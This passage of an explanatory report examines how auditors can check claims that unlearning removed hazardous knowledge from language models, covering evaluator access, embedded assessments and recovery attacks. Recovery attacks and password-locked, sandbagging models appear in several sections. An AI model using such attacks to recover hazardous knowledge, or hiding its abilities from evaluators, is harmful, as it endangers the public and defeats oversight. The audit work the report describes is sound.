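| AL1 | black-box, with minimal information | best practice | scores from written answers |
| AL2 | grey-box, with substantial information | the state of the art | also changes in loss and activations, depending on the interface |
| AL3 | white-box, with comprehensive information | more innovative | also UDS, J-Access and fine-tuning of the original |

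Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update or a model with low systemic risk, and AL3 a model with a large jump in capabilities or one whose release depends on the evaluation. These levels describe how deeply an evaluator can access a model, not which checkpoints they can see. So a developer could give an auditor white-box access to the unlearned model and still refuse every question about the original.

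They do argue that evaluators should keep access to the same model after a newer version replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. That argument applies to the original model, since the unlearned model replaces it. They also consider how much time evaluators get, which matters because a two-checkpoint audit has to run every test on both models. Evaluators may get more than 20 working days, but AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Less than a week might be enough to compare scores, but probably not to fine-tune both models under several settings.

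Brundage and colleagues classify audits by how much the conclusion depends on trusting the company. They recommend AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), which describes the best current practice, as the starting point for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

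Ruling out a false original is a small part of what AAL-4 requires, and a developer can easily provide a hash recorded in advance. The developer could therefore give good evidence that the checkpoint is genuine long before anyone can conduct a complete AAL-4 audit. Without that evidence, an auditor comparing two checkpoints at the lower levels would largely have to take the developer's word for which one is the original.

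Some developers now let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require some redactions.

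In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended significantly on the redacted material. An unlearning auditor would need at least these rights. A reader who sees only "the developer removed most of the knowledge" can't check which pre-unlearning checkpoint the auditor used or how the auditor measured the remaining knowledge.

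OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which they may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. For example, METR will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Such access would provide much of what a two-checkpoint audit of unlearning needs.

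Publication rules could still limit what an auditor reports. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's premises with access to at least one internal-only model. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about such models. A pre-unlearning checkpoint that OpenAI never released would presumably count as internal-only, so under the same terms an auditor could publish the unlearned model's score but not the checkpoint's.

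The auditor probably couldn't publish $R$ either. If readers know that chance is 25%, the unlearned model scores 31% and $R$ is 15%, they can calculate that the original scored 65%. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management would see the numbers, but the public would not.

OpenAI also decides whether Transluce gets any further access it requests, but Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. An unlearning auditor would benefit from the same right, because a refusal to show the original model would then at least be public.

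Conversations with employees could help establish which checkpoint is genuine. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a four-month project with a team of six inside OpenAI. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told an auditor working under these terms that unlearning had started from a different checkpoint, the auditor would need to get OpenAI's formal attestation or establish the claim independently before publishing it.

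Critics consider the access too limited. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. The company replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

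### Precedents for access to the original

OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it reported giving evaluators early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final release candidates. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment for deception and sabotage that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints.

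These public accounts show that developers can let outsiders compare versions of an unreleased model without publishing its weights, though none mentions a checkpoint saved just before unlearning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

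The closest precedent is the helpful-only model, a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators can use one to estimate the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities, which refusals would otherwise hide. Like the pre-unlearning checkpoint, it has hazardous knowledge that the developer doesn't want the public to use. Evaluators can query it through an interface while the developer keeps the weights. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could misuse such a model, for instance to help with a cyberattack, but think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably control such risks.

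A developer that already offers outsiders a helpful-only model would find it hard to argue that using the original model to answer their questions is too dangerous in principle. The original might still be more sensitive than the helpful-only model if the developer plans to publish the unlearned model.

If the original model refuses hazardous questions, its score will understate its knowledge, and the auditor may set the ceiling too low. A helpful-only version of the original can solve this problem, but comparing it with an ordinary unlearned model would mix the effect of unlearning with the effect of refusals. The developer should therefore remove the refusals from both models in the same way, then let the auditor compare these versions as well as the unmodified ones. Removing refusals usually takes some fine-tuning, which could bring back part of the unlearned knowledge.

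## When access to the unlearned model alone is enough

If a developer refuses all access to the original model or has already deleted it, the auditor has only the unlearned model to work with. Whether that is enough depends on what the developer claims and on whether the auditor is trying to confirm or refute the claim.

### Two claims

A developer might claim that its model stays below a danger threshold, even after someone fine-tunes it with a given amount of data and computing power. Let $A_B$ be the set of fine-tuning runs and other attacks that cost at most $B$, let $s$ be the score on a test of hazardous knowledge, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. The claim is then

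$$\max_{a \in A_B} s\big(a(\theta_{\text{un}})\big) \leq \tau.$$

The original model doesn't appear in this formula, so an auditor can test the claim on the unlearned model alone.

A developer might also claim that unlearning removed the knowledge. That claim is false if the original model never had the knowledge. A small model that never learned any virology would stay below the threshold no matter how little the unlearning did.

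The auditor can refute some claims about removal without the original model. If the developer says that all the knowledge is gone, the auditor can disprove this by getting the unlearned model to state a few facts that nobody could guess. The same facts would not disprove a claim that 90% is gone, because they may belong to the remaining 10%.

Claims about deleted records are harder to check, even with access to both models. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that different datasets can produce the same model. The final weights therefore can't prove whether a particular record was in the training data, and a developer could in principle "unlearn" a record without changing the model. They conclude that an auditor can only check whether the developer used a particular algorithm. *Auditable Unlearning for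 LLMs* (2026) adds that even retraining from scratch doesn't demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer. This limitation matters less for hazardous knowledge, where the main concern is what the model can do, not which document it learned from.

### Two verdicts

Failing a model is easier than passing it, because the auditor only has to find the knowledge once. To pass a model, the auditor has to show that the tests would have found the knowledge if it were there.

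Suppose that before a test, the probability that the knowledge remains is $p$. The test finds remaining knowledge with probability $d$, and reports knowledge that isn't there with probability $f$. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the knowledge remains is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

A plausible starting point is $p = 80\%$, given how much Deeb and Roger recovered from unlearned models. Assuming no false alarms, a clean result lowers this probability to 17% if the test finds hidden knowledge 95% of the time, but only to 67% if the test finds it half the time.

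If the test does find knowledge, the probability becomes

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

With no false alarms, this probability is 100%. But a test that finds "knowledge" in every model has $d = f = 1$, and the probability stays at 80%. An auditor therefore needs a low $f$ to trust a failing verdict and a high $d$ to trust a pass.

Running the test on the original model gives only part of the evidence for a high $d$, because it only shows that the test detects knowledge nobody has tried to hide. A multiple-choice test detects biology knowledge well in the original Zephyr-7B, but the RMU version scores near chance on it even though much of that knowledge is still in the weights. To find out whether a test detects suppressed knowledge, the auditor has to try it on a model with suppressed knowledge. Several such models are public, so the auditor doesn't need the original of the model under audit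 for this.

### Recovering knowledge without the original

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) designed a relearning test for an attacker who has the unlearned model but neither the original nor the complete forget set. The fine-tuning text is related to the removed material but doesn't directly answer any of the test questions. In one experiment, they took a model that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned it on questions about one of an author's books. The model then named another book by the same author, *Le Petit Sultan*, which the fine-tuning text never mentioned. Before the fine-tuning, it had called that book "Tensor Law". Nobody could guess the real title, so it must still have been in the weights.

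Their results on hazardous knowledge are harder to interpret. They asked Zephyr-7B 70 WMDP questions without the answer options and had GPT-4 score the replies. The average score was 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after unlearning by gradient ascent, and 5.2 after fine-tuning on general paragraphs based on public articles. But in one published example, the unlearned model's reply was mostly gibberish, so some of the improvement may have come from teaching the model to write readable sentences again. The paragraphs may also have taught it some relevant biology. Fine-tuning a model that never knew the material on the same paragraphs would show how much of the 3.5-point rise came from these two effects.

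Although the attacker in this scenario doesn't have the original model, Hu and colleagues used it themselves. They looked at questions that the original answered well and the unlearned model answered badly, and they compared the final scores with the original's. An auditor without the original could choose questions that similar public models answer well, but this model may never have been able to answer some of them.

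On TOFU, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against models that had undergone only a little unlearning, but success declined after about 40 steps of fine-tuning. An auditor who tested the model only at the end of a long fine-tuning run might therefore miss knowledge that a shorter run would have exposed.

An earlier study, Łucki, Wei and colleagues' *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), assumed an attacker who has the original or an equivalent model. Not every attack used it, however. These are the results for the RMU model on WMDP's biology questions, on which it scored 29.9% before the attacks and the original scored 64.4%:

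| Attack | Use of the original | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ten passages from the retain set | none | 61.6% |
| Removing a small share of the weights | none | 54.0% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | none | 31.8% |
| Cancelling one direction of the activations in each layer | finding the directions | 64.7% |
| Putting an optimised string before each question | choosing questions for the search and guiding it | 53.9% |

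They also developed a version of the fourth attack that doesn't need the original.

The fine-tuning result is strong evidence of remaining knowledge even without the original model's score. The fine-tuned model scored clearly above the 50% to 55% that O'Brien and colleagues' models reached from the answer options alone, and the ten passages of harmless biology used for fine-tuning could hardly account for the difference. The 54.0% from removing weights is less convincing by itself, because a model might reach it by guessing from the answer options.

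Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning a failure if any attack that doesn't teach the model the answers recovers substantial accuracy. By this standard, one successful attack is enough to fail a model, but an unsuccessful attack is only weak evidence that unlearning worked. An auditor who had only read answers from intermediate layers would have seen 31.8% accuracy and might have approved the RMU model.

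The equivalent model in their scenario is the unlearned model after fine-tuning has undone the unlearning. An auditor with the unlearned weights could also make this model, but only if the unlearning was weak. The original checkpoint is therefore hardest to replace when the unlearned model resists every attack, and such a model is also the most likely to deserve to pass the audit.

### Recovery through prompts

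An auditor may be able to recover knowledge without fine-tuning. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), whose results Microsoft Research announced in November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, used only prompts. The researchers taught an open model with three billion weights about TOFU's invented authors, then used four methods to make it unlearn two of these authors. Another language model wrote prompts and revised those that failed. Some prompts used role-play or false claims of authority. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each reply revealed.

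By this measure, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the replies leaked information, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning. One of the unlearned models had scored 0.999 out of 1 on a standard measure of forgetting.

The comparison suggests that unlearning achieved little, but Gupta and colleagues give no figure for a model that never saw the two authors, and that figure could be well above zero. Their main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. Another reply that counted as a leak described him as male.

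The judge also made mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten replies and found that the judge had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed a real one. In one of the wrong answers, the model said the author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer.

Some replies are much better evidence. One unlearned model reproduced word for word a long sentence from TOFU about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. Nobody could guess that wording, so this reply alone proves that the model had kept the fact. The study therefore shows that some facts survived unlearning, but not how many.

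### Tests that find knowledge in every model

*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Szyller and colleagues, 2025) shows how unreliable a test can be without the right control. Soft tokens are strings of numbers that take the place of words in a prompt. The attacker chooses a text and adjusts the numbers until the model produces it. The fewer soft tokens this takes, the more strongly the model seems to have memorized the text.

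They compared three kinds of Llama 2 model on answers about TOFU's authors:

| Model | Average number of soft tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 |
| Trained on TOFU, then unlearned with one of seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. An auditor with only the original and the unlearned model would have found the answers about equally easy to extract from both, and concluded that unlearning had failed. Only the comparison with the model that never saw TOFU shows that the test is useless. Access to the original would have made the wrong conclusion more convincing.

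A single soft token could also make the model produce 150 random characters, which were almost certainly not in its training data. The reason is that a soft token can hold a great deal of information. In Llama 2 7B it consists of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can store 65,536 bits. The characters came from a set of 94, so 150 of them contain

$$150 \times \log_2 94 \approx 983 \text{ bits}.$$

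The attacker has to know the text to find the soft tokens, and the soft tokens have ample capacity to store it. In the published version, Chen, Szyller and colleagues limit the conclusion to a "strong auditor setting", so it doesn't apply to someone who only asks questions.

Ordinary text in a prompt can also carry answers, though far fewer. Feng and colleagues estimate that the 100-token string used against the RMU model can hold about 1,500 bits. Storing the right option for 55% of WMDP's biology questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could contain all the answers needed for its score. An auditor can't tell from the score alone whether it did.

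The same reasoning leads to a test that needs no other model. The adversarial compression ratio divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If a 5-token prompt produces a 50-token passage, the ratio is 10, and the prompt was too short to spell out the passage. Feng and colleagues recommend treating a high ratio as strong evidence that the model still retains the text, and a low one as inconclusive. The prompt has to consist of ordinary tokens, since soft tokens can hold far more information.

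Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score on facts it was never trained on. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model published before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other questions in the set rose significantly, probably because it had picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written. So even a test on held-out facts needs a baseline score from a model that was never trained on them.

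### Tests that miss hidden knowledge

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) presents a test that reads a model's activations to find out which answer it recognises. It is based on a police method that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones. The test records the activations $x_j$ at the end of each answer option. From questions the model is known to answer correctly, it calculates the average difference between the right option and the wrong ones:

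$$w = \text{mean}\big(x_{\text{right}} - \text{mean}(x_{\text{wrong}})\big).$$

For a new question, the option with the largest value of $x_j \cdot w$ is the one the model seems to recognise.

Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. The test still identified the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% for questions the models couldn't answer. It also worked on models altered to hide their abilities, including one that needed a password to answer properly. After unlearning with RMU, however, the test's accuracy fell to its level on questions the model had never been able to answer.

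This does not prove that RMU removes knowledge. Łucki and colleagues restored an RMU model's biology score almost completely, either by fine-tuning it on ten passages or by cancelling part of its activations. Dingeto counts unlearning as erasure if no prompt, password or trigger brings the ability back, even if light fine-tuning can restore some of it. This definition is reasonable for predicting what ordinary users will see, but not for deciding whether the weights are safe to publish.

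The test had detected every other kind of hiding that Dingeto tried, so a test with a good record can still miss knowledge hidden in a different way. The auditor should validate the test on unlearned models known to have kept their knowledge, preferably ones made with the developer's own method. The test can identify the answer a model recognises from the unlearned model alone, but the version that flags concealment when the right answer isn't known is calibrated on the original model.

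A low score can also mean that a test doesn't work. Gupta and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages and counted only 2.95% of the replies as leaks, with none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. The models may have been unable to recall the facts in those languages, or the scoring, which measures overlap in wording, may have missed correct answers. Asking the original model the same translated questions would have distinguished between these explanations. Testing a public model on facts it certainly knows could do the same.

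Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, propose a framework inspired by the idea of a "proof of ignorance". It requires no retrained reference, no large set of shadow models (models trained on known data to calibrate a test) and no intrusive changes to the original training. They ran validation experiments to check that the framework was sound before using it to evaluate unlearning methods. The framework would have a great advantage for large language models, which usually have no retrained reference. But an auditor of hazardous knowledge would still need to check that it detects suppression in a large language model.

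*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) shows how an auditor could directly measure how detectable forgotten data is. The auditor repeatedly trains a model and makes it unlearn a forget set, choosing at random each time which batches of data go into that set. The auditor then tries to identify those batches from the unlearned model alone. Random guesses would be right half the time, so reliably better results show that the unlearning is weak. The results also give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, which measures how easily someone could tell the forgotten batches from the others.

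For this approach, the auditor needs access to the developer's training and unlearning procedures and has to run them many times. That is feasible for fine-tuning a small model but not for repeating the pretraining of a large one. The approach also tests the procedure rather than the released model, so it would miss any mistake the developer makes when applying the procedure to that model. Because the result is a lower bound, it can prove that a method is weak but not that it is strong.

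### What a pass requires

The unlearned model alone can support a pass on the threshold claim if the audit meets five conditions.

The auditor needs access to the unlearned model's weights to run all the fine-tuning that someone with a downloaded or stolen copy could. Inspecting the weights can't replace fine-tuning, since WeightWatch was unreliable without the pre-unlearning checkpoint.

The auditor must have validated the tests on three kinds of public model. A model with the knowledge shows that the questions work. An unlearned model known to have kept the knowledge, such as the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, shows that the tests detect suppressed knowledge. A model that never learned it, such as the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released, shows how much the tests raise scores when there is nothing to recover. The models should be about the same size as the audited model, because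 larger models may learn faster from the same fine-tuning.

The test questions must cover facts that the fine-tuning text neither contains nor implies. The auditor should ask them in several formats, since changing the format can reverse the result. Feng and colleagues searched for prompts that would produce the right answers from a model unlearned with NPO and from the original. They succeeded less often on the unlearned model than on the original when the model had to answer with a letter, but tended to succeed more often when it had to write out the answer.

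The auditor must fix the fine-tuning budget in advance. Every model would fail a test with an unlimited budget, because the auditor could teach it the material from scratch, as Maiwald and colleagues did with their filtered protein models. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information their tests add to the model. Within the budget, the auditor should vary the fine-tuning text, the learning rate and the stopping point.

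The auditor must set the threshold before seeing the results, as an absolute score rather than a share of the original model's score. One option is to apply the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the material, then set the threshold slightly above that model's score. If the threshold is meant to show danger rather than ignorance, experts in the field have to decide at what score the model would be useful to an attacker.

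The number of questions matters too. Suppose the threshold is 35% and the model scores 31% after fine-tuning. With 400 questions, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is

$$0.31 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{400}} \approx 0.348,$$

so the model just passes. With 100 questions the upper end is about 38.6%, and the result is inconclusive. If the auditor tries many fine-tuning settings and keeps the highest score, some of that score will be luck. Before failing the model, the auditor should repeat the winning run and test it on new questions.

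Even a pass under these conditions covers only the attacks the auditor tried. According to Shankar and colleagues, no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against attackers who have the weights and adapt to the unlearning method. The report should therefore state the budget and the kinds of attack along with the score.

### Open releases

If the developer plans to publish the unlearned model's weights, an auditor with those weights has the same access as a future attacker and can test the threshold claim without the original. If the unlearning worked, theft of the original would also do the most additional harm in this case, which is a good reason not to share it.

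The auditor should complete the tests before publication. The budget should be generous, because attackers will have years to improve their methods, and a model that only just passes today may fail against later attacks.

If the developer also claims to have removed a certain share of the knowledge, it can report the pre-unlearning model's score on the same questions, with evidence of which checkpoint it tested.

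### Closed models behind an interface

If the developer keeps the weights private and users can only send prompts, the auditor can test what users could get out of the model through the same interface. This is enough to fail a model that reveals facts nobody could guess. It can also support a limited pass, meaning that a given number of prompts of certain kinds didn't raise the score above the threshold. The developer should let the auditor send more prompts than ordinary users can and see at least as much of each reply.

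Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the interface without receiving its weights. Hu and colleagues point out that a relearning attack may also work through this interface, in which case an audit that uses only prompts would be too weak.

Someone testing a model through an interface also can't tell whether knowledge was removed from the weights or only blocked outside them. Łucki and colleagues excluded one supposed unlearning method from their study because it filters prompts before they reach the model and leaves the weights unchanged. Through an interface, such a filter could look the same as successful unlearning, but it wouldn't protect against someone who stole the weights.

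*Seamless Deception* (2026) warns that auditing a model through an interface alone may be unreliable, because the model's answers may conceal its knowledge. It recommends giving auditors the weights of new models. For a closed model, the auditor could use the unlearned weights on the developer's premises. That would be enough to test whether the threshold claim would hold if someone stole the weights, but not to confirm how much knowledge the developer had removed.

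### Models whose original is already public

If anyone can download the original model, the auditor should use it, since this adds no risk of theft. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

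According to 新智元's Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the researchers stopped asking for a letter and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

An auditor could have measured these probabilities without the original, but could not have selected the questions in the same way. The original was more useful for finding out how unlearning had suppressed the knowledge. One model had about 460,000 neurons, the small units inside its layers. In several of the models, returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. This experiment requires the original because the auditor has to know the neurons' earlier state.

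The public model must also be the exact checkpoint the developer applied unlearning to. If the developer first trained the public model further on private biology data, the last checkpoint before unlearning isn't public. Comparing the unlearned model with the public one would then mix the effects of both steps, and might miss knowledge that came from the private data. If the public model is the original, publishing an unlearned version doesn't keep the knowledge from attackers, because they can download the original.

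### A decision procedure

1. Write down the developer's claim. If it says that the model stays below a threshold, continue with step 2. If it says that the developer removed all or part of the knowledge, go to step 6.
2. Decide who the attacker is. For an open release or a thief, obtain weight access to the unlearned model. For users of a closed model, obtain at least the access that they have, including any fine-tuning.
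3. Fix the threshold, the budget and the held-out questions. Validate the tests on public models that have the knowledge, hide it and never learned it. If the tests can't distinguish these models, replace them.
4. Attack the unlearned model within the budget. If its score is above the threshold and the result holds on new questions, fail it.
5. If the upper confidence limit of the highest score is below the threshold, pass the model for the stated attacks and budget. Otherwise, add questions or report that the result is inconclusive. Access to the original isn't needed for either verdict.
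6. For a claim of removal, first look for remaining knowledge in the unlearned model. If the developer claims to have removed everything, facts that a model without the knowledge couldn't guess or infer are enough to reject the claim.
7. If the claim survives or concerns only a share of the knowledge, ask for the original's scores on the same questions. Use the public original if there is one, or have the developer run the test on a checkpoint it can show to be genuine. Ask for activations or weights only if the claim depends on them.
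8. If the developer refuses or has deleted the original, report what the unlearned model can do and leave the claim of removal unconfirmed.
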